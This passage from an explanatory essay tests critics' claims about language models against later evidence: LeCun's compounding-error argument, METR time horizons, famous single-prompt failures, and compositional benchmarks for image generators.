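*a*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *e*)*a*ₜ + *r*(1 − *a*ₜ)

For an answer that starts on track, the solution is

*a*ₜ = *r*/(*r* + *e*) + [*e*/(*r* + *e*)](1 − *e* − *r*)ᵗ

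The second term approaches zero as the number of steps grows, leaving *r*/(*r* + *e*). With *e* = 1% and *r* = 20%, that is 0.20/0.21, or about 95%. The probability settles near this value within about twenty steps, so a run is as likely to be on track at step 1,000,000 as at step 1,000. Setting *r* to zero gives LeCun's formula and its 0.004% probability at 1,000 steps.

A model that can recover from errors may be on track at step 1,000 despite having gone wrong earlier. Its chance of completing all 1,000 steps without an error is still 0.004%, and it typically goes off track nine or ten times. Whether these errors matter depends on the task. A reasoning model can abandon a dozen attempts in its scratch work and still give the right answer, but an agent that deletes the only copy of a file can't restore it by noticing the mistake later.

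Miranda offers the model as a hypothesis to test and reports no results. The 20% used here is only an illustration, and a real language model might be less likely to recover the longer it has been off track.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Language models sometimes correct themselves. In *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, Sawtell-Rickson (2025) gave a small Llama 3 model an opening that named Mark Zuckerberg as the CEO of Apple. The model continued with "Wait, no that's not true" and named Facebook instead. On other attempts, it continued as if the false statement were true.

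The best controlled evidence comes from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned each of a set of five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and most of the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet when they had to answer immediately, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

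The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors they put in the history, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The scoring counted each addition separately, so a wrong total from an earlier turn did not by itself make the next turn wrong. The models were apparently continuing a pattern of mistakes. Larger models handled long histories better in general, but errors in the history affected them no less.

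For models that answer immediately, LeCun's assumption of a constant error rate can be too optimistic. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a formula for the case where errors make later errors more likely. The failure rate at step *t* is *q*(1 + *c*)ᵗ⁻¹, where *q* is the failure rate with no earlier errors and *c* is the effect of earlier errors. If both are 1%, the failure rate reaches 2.7% by step 100. Nobody has fitted this formula to data, so it only illustrates how the problem could grow.

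The effect disappeared when Sinha and colleagues let the Qwen3 models reason before answering. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. The models seem to have ignored the old mistakes instead of finding and fixing them, since their written reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

Reasoning also greatly increased the largest number of additions a model could complete in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, completed no more than six, while the same company's reasoning model, R1, completed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432 and GPT-5 completed 2,176. If LeCun's formula applied to these additions, GPT-5's result would imply an error rate of about one in 10,000 per addition. The sum is an easy case because a model can add the numbers in separate groups instead of carrying out all 2,176 steps in order.

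Accuracy still falls with length in reasoning models, but the curve has a different shape. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, ran about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The eight tasks were repetitive ones such as reversing a list. A curve of the form (1 − *r*)ⁿ did not fit the results well. They got a much better fit by supposing that small inaccuracies in the model's attention mechanism, which selects the relevant earlier tokens, add up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. In the simplest version of their formula, accuracy on a task of length *c* is

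*a* = 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²))

where *r* is a noise rate. If *r* is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50 and 63% at length 100. An exponential curve that also passed through 63% at length 100 would already be down to 80% at length 50. So there is a long stretch in which the model is almost always right, followed by a steep drop. Their formula failed completely on one task until they modified it, and repetitive tasks like these say little about essays or software. But errors do accumulate here, as LeCun said, even though his formula describes the result badly.

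### Checking every step

Engineers can also stop errors from accumulating by catching each one before the next step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. Leading models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

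The researchers' system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without one mistake. It asked a language model for a single move at a time and showed it only what it needed for that move, so no long history could mislead it. It then sampled further answers until one was *k* votes ahead of every other, and discarded answers whose format suggested that the model was confused. If the model gets a move right with probability *p* and always makes the same mistake otherwise, the right move wins the vote with probability

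1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

With a 1% error rate and a lead of three votes, the wrong move wins about once in a million steps, so the chance of solving the full puzzle is about one in three. That chance rises to 99% with a lead of four votes and is effectively zero without voting.

This is strong evidence against the claim that long tasks are impossible, because the researchers used relatively small autoregressive models that did no long reasoning. But they divided the task into steps beforehand, and an ordinary program ran the votes. Voting also works only when the right answer is more likely than any particular wrong one. The long machine-checked proofs of 2026 rely on the same principle, with Lean doing the checking.

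### Time horizons

Real work rarely comes in identical steps, so the research organisation METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR ran AI agents on software and reasoning tasks and fitted a curve to their success rates. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

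The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that these results could be explained by a constant hazard, meaning that a given agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. If so, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, and the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15. Ord took the fit as a sign that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. Of the data from realistic work, these results come closest to LeCun's formula, with minutes in place of tokens.

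Ord gave up the constant-hazard hypothesis in February 2026. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reanalyses METR's data using the curve exp(−(*t*/*s*)ᵏ), where *t* is the length of the task and *s* sets the scale. The hazard is constant if *k* = 1, and a *k* below 1 means that failure becomes less likely as the task goes on. The estimated *k* was around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

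But this too may be a mistake, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed in November. Suppose every task has a constant hazard but some tasks are harder per minute than others. The long tasks on which an agent still succeeds will mostly be the easier ones, so the hazard will appear to fall with length. Zhao avoided this problem by using repeated runs of the same task. If hazards are constant, an agent should succeed in both of two runs of a task about as often as it succeeds in one run of a task twice as long. The repeated runs gave no evidence of a falling hazard for any model. They gave some evidence of a rising hazard for the five strongest models in METR's older data, but in the newer data the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The hazard might also appear to rise because tasks get harder for an AI faster than they get longer for a person. A constant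 hazard is therefore still a reasonable approximation, but nobody has established whether agents get more or less reliable as they work.

The horizons have grown very quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The exact figures are uncertain, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The trend is less uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling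 time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

Under Ord's original model, going from one hour to 27 means the failure rate per minute of human work fell roughly 27-fold. This doesn't contradict the algebra, since LeCun had allowed for a smaller *e*, but "doomed" poorly describes a system whose failure rate halves every few months.

LeCun's argument is stronger on reliability. With a 50% horizon of 27 hours, a constant hazard rate implies a 99% horizon of about 23 minutes, and the curve with *k* = 0.6 implies less than two minutes. Both are extrapolations, and Ord warns that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. Models also need some sign of an error to recover from it, which many tasks don't provide. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable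 Tasks* (2026).

### "Doomed" and "dead end"

LeCun has not withdrawn the formula. In his slides for a New York University seminar in September 2025, a year after the first reasoning models were released, he still described autoregressive models as "doomed". He gave (1 − *e*)ⁿ, noted that it assumed independent errors, and called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)", according to the trade publication PPC Land.

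In the 2024 interview, LeCun expected systems that planned an answer before giving it to appear within a few years, with a blueprint "extremely different" from that of autoregressive language models. The first reasoning model, o1, arrived that same year, and it is autoregressive. LeCun could reply that he meant planning in an abstract representation, not scratch work written in words. But his forecast was about how such systems would be built, and the first ones kept the autoregressive design and changed the training.

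The claim that autoregressive models cannot give long correct answers without a major redesign is therefore *met*, and so is the 2024 forecast about the blueprint. LeCun identified a real problem, since accuracy tends to fall with length, but he was wrong that fixing it would require giving up autoregressive models. As of the 2025 seminar, he still thought the argument held.

LeCun's wider claim, that language models are a dead end on the way to human-level AI, does not depend on the formula. In a debate with the physicist Adam Brown, which The Decoder reported, he argued that predicting tokens works for language because a vocabulary is finite, whereas a video can continue in endless ways. He said that attempts to learn how the world works by predicting every pixel had failed. His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract summary of what comes next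 and leaves out details such as the texture of a carpet. He now works on this at his own company, AMI Labs.

His second argument is about data. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, fifty times as much as the text used to train a large language model. His figures at the 2025 seminar were nearly equal, at 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes for the child and 0.9 × 10¹⁴ for the model. Neither comparison proves much, because video is very repetitive, and Fridman objected that language is already compressed. LeCun's better point is that people rarely write down what every infant learns by watching, such as how an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table.

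Prediction errors can also build up in a world model. Sawtell-Rickson points out that a system that predicts each state of the world from the previous one will drift from reality if its predictions are imperfect. LeCun proposes planning at several levels of detail, which should reduce the number of steps at each level. But if that is a fair answer for JEPA, so is error correction for language models.

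LeCun repeated the wider claim throughout 2026. In January he told The New York Times that the industry was heading for a dead end (interview summarized in NYU, 2026). Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports the same view from a conference in July. By November he was saying that training on text alone would never produce human-level intelligence, according to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026, in Chinese). Limiting the claim to text alone makes it very hard to refute, since the leading models also learn from images and reinforcement learning.

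The dead-end claim is *still standing*, because no AI built by any method yet has the full range of human abilities, including the driving and housework that LeCun often mentions. This supports LeCun only weakly, because his preferred architecture hasn't produced such an AI either. Language models have meanwhile become much more capable than he suggested in 2024, when he said they "can't really reason".

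## Single prompts offered as proof of missing understanding

Much of the public argument about language models has relied on single prompts, which are simpler than LeCun's formula. A critic asks a model a question that a child could answer, gets an absurd answer, and concludes that the model understands nothing. Most of the famous examples date from 2020 to 2022, so several newer generations of models can now be tested on them.

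### Trophies, keys and grape juice

Marcus published the first well-known collection in January 2020, in The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*. GPT-2, an OpenAI model, had learned to predict text from 40 gigabytes of web pages, with no built-in knowledge of grammar, space or time. Marcus treated it as a test of John Locke's idea that the mind starts as a blank slate. He typed the beginning of a passage and GPT-2 continued it:

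- Two trophies on a table plus another made "five trophies".
- Four plates with one cookie on each held 24 cookies.
- Keys left in a pub were now "on that old genie in a little tower in England".
- A person who grew up in Athens spoke fluent Greek, but one from Mykonos spoke fluent Creole.

GPT-2's answers also changed from run to run. It completed the same sentences about a man from Delphi with Greek, Latin or "Coptic Arabic" as his language. Marcus concluded that the blank-slate experiment had failed and that it was time to invest in other approaches.

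GPT-3, about a hundred times larger, came out that May. OpenAI did not give Marcus and Davis access, so a colleague ran their prompts for them. One prompt in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) described a thirsty person with a bad cold who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Another prompt described a dining table too wide for a doorway, and in GPT-3's continuation the door was removed and then cut in half with a table saw. In a further continuation, a lawyer with stained trousers went to court in a bathing suit.

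Marcus and Davis knew that different wording could help. When they explained the task and offered a choice between a dangerous mixture and a safe one, GPT-3 correctly called the juice safe. They objected that a user can't know in advance which wording will work. That is a good reason not to trust GPT-3 with a question about poisons, but it weakens the claim that the model lacked the knowledge. In *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, an early rerun of the GPT-2 examples, GPT-3 handled every example tested once the prompt attributed the answers to Stephen Hawking.

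### The reruns

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine of the prompts that GPT-2 had failed and six that the original GPT-3 had failed. Alexander (2022), in *My Bet*, counted five to seven of the nine and 4.5 of the six as fixed. The half point was for a prompt about a lawyer, because the newer version still had the lawyer wear a bathing suit but added an excuse for the judge.

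Alexander thought that the prompts caused some of the remaining errors. GPT-3 completed a prompt about someone who grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, with the claim that the person spoke fluent Spanish. Americans don't usually tell each other that they are fluent in English, so Spanish is a reasonable way to continue such a sentence. When Alexander asked for the person's most likely first language, GPT-3's answer was English.

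Davis and Marcus replied by rerunning their whole set of prompts, including those GPT-3 had got right in 2020. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) reports a much smaller improvement, from 45% correct to 50%. Some answers had got worse. When asked how many frogs are on a log if it starts with six, two leave and three join, the 2020 model correctly answered seven, but the 2022 model answered five.

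They also pointed out that Alexander had tested only earlier failures and so could not have found deterioration. This selection can make an unchanged model appear to improve. If a model has an even chance of getting each prompt right on any run, rerunning six failures on the same model will produce three correct answers on average, and at least four about a third of the time. Davis and Marcus did grade strictly, though. They failed an otherwise sensible answer about eating soup without a spoon because it suggested asking the waiter for a fork. They also found that the 2022 model strayed from the subject much less.

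GPT-4 answered most of the GPT-3 list correctly in 2023, according to *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* (Todd, 2025), and users who reworded a few of the prompts got equally good answers. Current chatbots correctly count the trophies, locate the keys and recognize that the juice is safe to drink. They also answer correctly when the prompts use umbrellas instead of trophies and cherry juice instead of grape juice, so memorizing the published examples can't fully explain their success.

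### What one prompt can prove

A single failure refutes the claim that a model is reliable, if anyone has made that claim. It is weak evidence of how often the model fails, and almost no evidence of whether a different model trained by the same method would fail too. Marcus came close to conceding the point about frequency in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), where he wrote that with so little access, he and Davis could develop at best "a pretty good hunch".

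A single success proves even less. If a model fails a fraction *p* of questions of some kind, the chance that it passes *n* new ones in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. So it takes about 300 straight passes to be reasonably confident that the failure rate is below 1%. The questions have to be new because the model may have seen existing ones in training.

### Bears, arithmetic and a pushed table

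Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that the models failed because a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, which they defined as the relation between language and something outside it. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. It can manage small talk, but when an islander chased by a bear asks how to fight it off with some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to say. GPT-2 had no useful reply to the bear message either. It also failed to complete "Three plus five equals", a task they argued would be beyond any pure language model.

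The arithmetic claim was out of date when they presented the paper that July. OpenAI had reported in May that GPT-3, after seeing a few examples, could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly. Current models also give sensible advice about bears. None of this refutes the paper's definition of meaning, since anyone who accepts it can say that the octopus has just become a better imitator. But Bender and Koller expected the octopus's replies to show that it didn't understand, and current models' replies to their examples no longer show this.

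LeCun gave the example of an object on a pushed table in a January 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He believed that no text explains that the object moves with the table, so a model trained only on text would never learn it, even "GPT-5000". Language models were answering the question correctly within about a year. His claim doesn't cover models that also learn from images, but text-only models such as DeepSeek's R1 get it right too.

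Later models may have trained on the interview, which itself put an explanation into text. But they can also say what happens to a coin on a book that someone slides across a desk, or to a full glass on a tray that stops suddenly. LeCun seems to have underestimated how much physics a model can learn from sentences about other things. In the 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman suggested that a model could work out gravity from enough jokes about dropped cups. LeCun replied that most such knowledge is "just not present in text". He was wrong about the table, though he may still be right about the knowledge needed to load a dishwasher.

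### Hofstadter's nonsense questions

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and his colleague David Bender asked GPT-3 questions that had no sensible answer. They asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time, and the answer was October 2016. When they asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, the answer was toast and fruit. In an essay for The Economist, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* (2022), Hofstadter called GPT-3 "cluelessly clueless", meaning that it had no idea that it had no idea.

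*Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, showed that GPT-3 could reject nonsense questions if the prompt told it to answer them with "yo be real". Commenters argued about how much this hint helped. One estimated that it raised GPT-3's prior probability that a question was nonsense from about one in 10,000 to one in three. Reaching 80% would then take evidence favouring nonsense by a factor of about 8, instead of about 40,000. Crude clues, such as "Obama" appearing near "prime number", might supply the smaller factor without any understanding. Another commenter found that GPT-3, given the hint, also rejected a sensible question about Warren Harding's great-grandparents.

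At the end of 2022, users reported that ChatGPT handled Hofstadter's questions without a hint, which made much of this argument moot. Hofstadter had suggested that recognizing absurdity might require a system that could also see, hear and act.

Some models still accept subtler nonsense. Arena, a company that compares AI models, published results from BullshitBench, Peter Gostev's set of 100 new questions that use real terms from law, medicine, finance, software and physics but make no sense. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of them, GPT-5.4 rejected 48% and GPT-4o-mini only 2%. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, and it made results worse in several model families, perhaps because training on solvable problems teaches a model to produce a solution. Three language models graded the answers and agreed about 80% of the time. One was Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself, so its exact lead is somewhat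 suspect, but bias probably doesn't explain all of its 43-point lead over GPT-5.4.

### Altered riddles and counted letters

Changing a famous riddle is an easy way to test whether a model is responding to the prompt or repeating a memorized answer. In one riddle, a boy's father has just died, a surgeon says "I can't operate on this boy, he's my son", and the answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Soffer, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning*, rewrote the riddle to state that the father was the surgeon. Some models still answered that the surgeon was the mother. Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026), in *Absurd World*, automate this kind of test by changing the objects, actions and events in everyday scenarios while keeping the logic needed to solve them.

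SimpleBench, a multiple-choice test whose questions are mostly unpublished, measures progress on problems of this sort. In one public example, someone drops ice cubes into a pan where an egg is frying, and the test-taker must work out, despite some distracting arithmetic, how many whole cubes remain a little later. The answer is none. GPT-4o scored 18% in 2024 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% in November 2025, against 84% for a small group of people. The best models were therefore still missing physical trick questions like Marcus and Davis's in late 2025, but only slightly more often than people did.

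Letter counting became famous in 2024, when chatbots kept saying that "strawberry" has two r's. A model receives the word as one or a few tokens, not as ten letters, so to count the letters it must have learned how each token is spelled. A reasoning model can write the letters out and count them, and a model with tools can run a one-line program. Models that answer immediately have stayed unreliable. In August 2025, the newly released GPT-5 told one user that "blueberry" has three b's. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) found that average accuracy fell as low as 32% on some tasks involving the letters in words. In its counting tests, word length and the number of letters to count mattered more than how the word was split into tokens. These errors are weak evidence about understanding, since a person who can't spell "strawberry" may still know what a strawberry is.

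### Whether the next model fixes it

Alexander extrapolated from a pattern. A critic shows that a model fails at something trivial and says the task needs real intelligence, a bigger model does it a year or two later, and the critic finds a slightly harder task. He allowed that Marcus might be right about some missing ingredient, but none of the examples showed what it was. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022), Alexander added that a five-year-old had scored 73% on Marcus's questions, against 63% for GPT-3. The child presumably had a model of the world despite the wrong answers, so wrong answers alone don't show that GPT-3 lacked one.

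Marcus accepted that models had become more likely to answer any given prompt correctly, but saw "zero qualitative change". He offered to bet that, given a day with GPT-4, he and Davis could find many new failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander declined because he also expected them to succeed. Pinker also doubted that each larger model would avoid the last one's blunders, and said that even if it did, this would not show progress towards general intelligence.

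Marcus would probably have won the bet. For *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, Arkoudas (2023) wrote 21 new problems and found that GPT-4 often failed. In one, a woman's pulse is measured at 9 a.m. and her blood pressure at 7 p.m., and she dies at 11 p.m. When asked whether she was alive at noon, GPT-4 did not give a definite answer.

By 2025 the same approach needed more care. When Marcus asked ChatGPT for a table of American states with their populations and incomes, it left out some states. It also miscounted the vowels in the names of Canadian provinces. Todd pointed out that Marcus had used the free version, which ran GPT-4o, and reported that o1 made none of these mistakes on the table of states, even with a column of vowel counts. Marcus's prompts were a fair test of the product most people were using, but didn't establish what language models could do.

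Alexander was right about the prompts he discussed, though a little optimistic about the speed, because results on the full GPT-3 list had barely improved by 2022. He gave model size too much credit, since training models to follow instructions and to reason before answering also helped a great deal. Newer models do not automatically do better. On the nonsense test, Google's score fell from 48% with Gemini 3 Pro to 37% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the kind of backsliding Davis and Marcus had warned about. Marcus's claim that new failures are always easy to find has become much weaker for everyday questions, but it still holds for questions designed to mislead.

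Hofstadter changed his position more than the other critics. In a 2023 interview featured in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that he feared AI would soon eclipse humans.

| Prediction or example | Verdict | Critic's later view |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus's GPT-2 prompts | Met | Accepts that examples get fixed, but sees no qualitative change (2022) |
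| Marcus and Davis's GPT-3 prompts | Met | The same (2022) |
| Marcus: new failures of the same kind stay easy to find | Narrowed | Was still offering new examples in 2025 |
| Bender and Koller's bear and arithmetic prompts | Met | Bender still denies that language models understand (2025) |
| LeCun's object on a table | Met | Still says most such knowledge is missing from text (2024) |
| Hofstadter's nonsense questions | Narrowed | Changed his mind about deep learning (2023) |

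## Controlled tests of whether image generators follow descriptions

Image generators give a clearer test of understanding than chatbots do, because anyone can look at a picture and see whether the horse is above or below the astronaut. They also suit controlled experiments, since researchers can generate thousands of pictures from prompts that differ by one word and have people or programs check them. These experiments test compositionality, which is getting the meaning of a whole from its parts and how they are arranged. Five abilities matter most:

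- *Attribute binding* is attaching each property to the object it belongs to, as in "a red cube on top of a blue cube".
- *Spatial relations* put objects in the right places, as in "a teacup under a cylinder". Many tests add actions such as chasing, where it matters who does what to whom.
- *Counting* is producing the right number of things, as in "a pear cut into seven pieces arranged in a ring".
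- *Negation* is leaving out what the prompt rules out, as in "a non-red cup".
- *Part-whole structure* is giving an object the parts the prompt specifies, as in "a rabbit with four ears".

### The failures of 2022

OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022. Its accompanying paper, *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), reported one of the system's main weaknesses, which was trouble with prompts about two cubes of different colours. GLIDE, an older OpenAI generator, did better on these prompts.

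Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022), in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, gave the system fourteen prompts that they expected to be hard and looked at ten pictures for each. At least one picture was completely right for five of the prompts, but no prompt produced ten correct pictures. DALL-E 2 nearly always included every object when a prompt named two or three, and it usually used each requested colour, though not necessarily on the right object. It succeeded once in ten tries when asked for a red basketball with flowers on it in front of a blue one with a similar pattern. When the prompt was "an old man is talking to his parents", it never drew anyone older than the old man. The three pointed out that one good picture in ten may be plenty for an illustrator, but that rate is unacceptable in a system that people's safety depends on.

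That May, Google announced its own generator, Imagen, and said it had a deep understanding of language. Marcus replied with an essay, *Horse rides astronaut*. Imagen could draw an astronaut riding a horse, but Marcus reproduced four of its attempts to draw a horse riding an astronaut, and all four failed. The two prompts use nearly the same words, so a system that gets only the common arrangement right may be relying on patterns common in its training data rather than on the sentence.

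Conwell and Ullman (2022), in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, tested this idea with 15 basic relations, eight physical (such as *in*, *on* and *under*) and seven involving agents (such as *pushing* and *helping*). They made five prompts for each relation by pairing things at random from a list of twelve, including a box, a teacup, a robot and an iguana. They kept the first 18 pictures that DALL-E 2 produced for each of the 75 prompts, and 169 people picked out the ones that matched, on average only 22%. The raters accepted 87% of the pictures of a child touching a bowl but 11% of those of a monkey touching an iguana. DALL-E 2 could also easily draw a spoon in a cup, but not a cup on a spoon. Like the network that could carry out "jump" but failed on "jump twice", it had learned particular combinations better than the rule for combining them.

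### Why early systems mixed things up

Much of the trouble started with CLIP, the OpenAI model that linked text to pictures in DALL-E 2. CLIP has one network that turns a picture into a vector and another that turns a caption into a vector. It trained on 400 million pictures with their captions, in batches. If *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between picture *i* and caption *j*, the training algorithm tries to reduce

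−log [ exp(*s*ᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ/τ) ]

where τ is a scaling constant and the sum covers every caption in the batch. This quantity is small when the picture is much more similar to its own caption than to the others. But the others are about beaches, dogs and birthday cakes. To find the caption for a red cube on a blue cube, CLIP only has to notice cubes, red and blue. Ignoring word order would cost it something only if the same batch also had a caption about a blue cube on a red cube, and that almost never happens.

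A test called Winoground measures the resulting blindness. Each item has two pictures and two captions made of the same words in a different order, and the model has to match them up. Marcus and colleagues noted that none of the models the test's designers tried in 2022, including CLIP, did significantly better than chance. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023) tested CLIP on simple coloured shapes and found that it could recognize a colour or a shape but did no better than chance at telling which colour went with which shape.

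DALL-E 2 turned the user's prompt into a single CLIP vector and then drew a picture from that vector. OpenAI checked what the vector contained by encoding existing pictures and having the system redraw them. The redrawn objects often had swapped colours, apparently because the encoding lost the information about which colour belonged to which object.

Other generators, such as Stable Diffusion, keep a separate vector for each word. They start from random noise and remove it over many steps, and at each step every region of the picture consults the words through attention. Region *i* gives word *j* the weight

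*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ/√*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ₘ/√*d*)

where *q*ᵢ is a vector computed from the region, *k*ⱼ is one computed from the word, and *d* is their length. The region then takes in a mixture of the words' contents in proportion to these weights. If part of the lower cube gives some weight to "red", that part turns reddish. Nothing in the formula makes the regions that attend to "red" the same ones that attend to the upper cube, so the model has to learn this from examples, and one word's property can leak into another object.

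Neither problem fully explains the horse and the astronaut. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* cites a finding that replacing Imagen's text encoder, which was trained on language alone, with CLIP's made Imagen worse at colours and positions. Even with the better encoder, Imagen drew the astronaut riding the horse. Pictures of people on horses are far more common than pictures of horses on people, and a generator that can't reliably work out from the prompt who should ride whom will tend to draw the arrangement most common in its training data.

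### The remedies

Developers first improved the training captions. Text next to pictures on the web often barely describes what is in them, so OpenAI trained DALL-E 3, released in 2023, mostly on detailed captions written by another model. Many developers also replaced CLIP's text encoder with a large language model, which has learned grammar from far more text.

Another approach corrects the model's attention while it generates an image, without retraining the model. At each step, a program checks whether the regions attending to "red" overlap with those attending to the cube that should be red. If they don't, it adjusts the partly generated image to increase the overlap. *Predicated Diffusion* (2023) expresses such requirements in predicate logic. *CoBind* (2026), which also needs no retraining, argues for this approach because more data and stronger encoders improve the average image but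 are expensive and don't directly control which property goes with which object.

Having a model plan the picture first is the remedy with the largest measured effect. *DraCo* (2025) trains a model to make a low-resolution draft before the final version. A simpler method is to have a language model rewrite the prompt to spell out whatever the user left implicit. Hu, Bell and Zheng tested this in *GenOlympiad* (2026), using OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 and a set of very hard prompts. The generator got 14.9% of the tasks completely right with the original prompts and 33.0% with prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol. Using a smaller model to rewrite the prompts made almost no difference.

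That result partly supports Marcus, who had argued that the problem was the systems' understanding of language, not their ability to draw. The experiment improved the instructions without changing the generator. But another neural network improved them, and Marcus had a different remedy in mind.

### What the benchmarks measure

GenEval, published in 2023, became the standard test. It has 553 short prompts in six categories, including counts from two to four, two objects with different colours, and simple positions. A program grades the pictures, using one neural network to find the objects and another, CLIP, to classify their colours. To check whether one object is above or to the left of another, the program compares the coordinates of the boxes around them.

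The scores have risen a lot. *DraCo* lists Stable Diffusion XL, a 2023 model, at 0.55 overall, 0.23 for assigning two colours correctly and 0.15 for position. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) reports that the model of the same name scores 0.87 overall and 0.85 for position.

These numbers understate the progress because the grader is out of date. Its object detector was trained on ordinary photographs and can miss a dining table shown from an unusual angle. It also tends to fail a correct picture of a suitcase under a table, because the two objects' bounding boxes overlap. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 23,000 human judgements of pictures from eight models. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022, the human and automatic scores were within three points of each other. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, also known as Nano Banana, the automatic score was 75.4% and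 the human score 93.1%. With rewritten prompts the human score reached 96.7%, which leaves the test almost no room to measure further improvement. *EPIC* (2026) checked 227 of its system's pictures that GenEval's grader had failed, and GPT-5.5 judged 84% of them correct.

Other automatic graders have problems too. *SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) compared three automatic scores with four people's ratings of 500 pictures. Two had almost no correlation with the human ratings: GenEval's (−0.03) and that of T2I-CompBench++ (−0.02), an extended version of another popular test that relies on object detectors. SANEval's own grader, which uses language models to interpret the prompt and a detector with no fixed vocabulary, reached 0.22, but this fell to 0.10 when the researchers stopped rounding the average human rating. SANEval's scores for six models, mostly from 2025, are therefore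 weak evidence of how well those models follow descriptions. The highest scores were 0.50 out of 1 on simple prompts and 0.40 on hard ones, and it is impossible to tell how much of the shortfall comes from grading errors. Models that answer questions about a picture are a common alternative, but *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon, 2024) reports that such graders did not significantly outperform a simple CLIP similarity score on a hard set of real errors.

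Kamath and colleagues also built a harder test, GenEval 2, and had people grade the generated images. Each of its 800 prompts contains three to ten elements, which can be objects, properties, numbers or relations. For example, "Four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts, got 85.3% of the elements right but only 35.8% of the prompts completely right.

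Compounding errors explain most of the gap between those two figures, as in LeCun's formula. If each element had an independent 85.3% chance of being right, a prompt with *n* elements would succeed with probability 0.853ⁿ. This is 62% for three elements and 20% for ten, and the average over the eight lengths is 38%, very near the actual result. On the longest prompts, the leading models' average success rate was close to zero, which is lower than the formula predicts, so combining many elements does cause some extra difficulty. But an error rate of one in seven per element is enough to make a model fail most of these prompts, even if it has no special difficulty combining elements.

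### The newest scores

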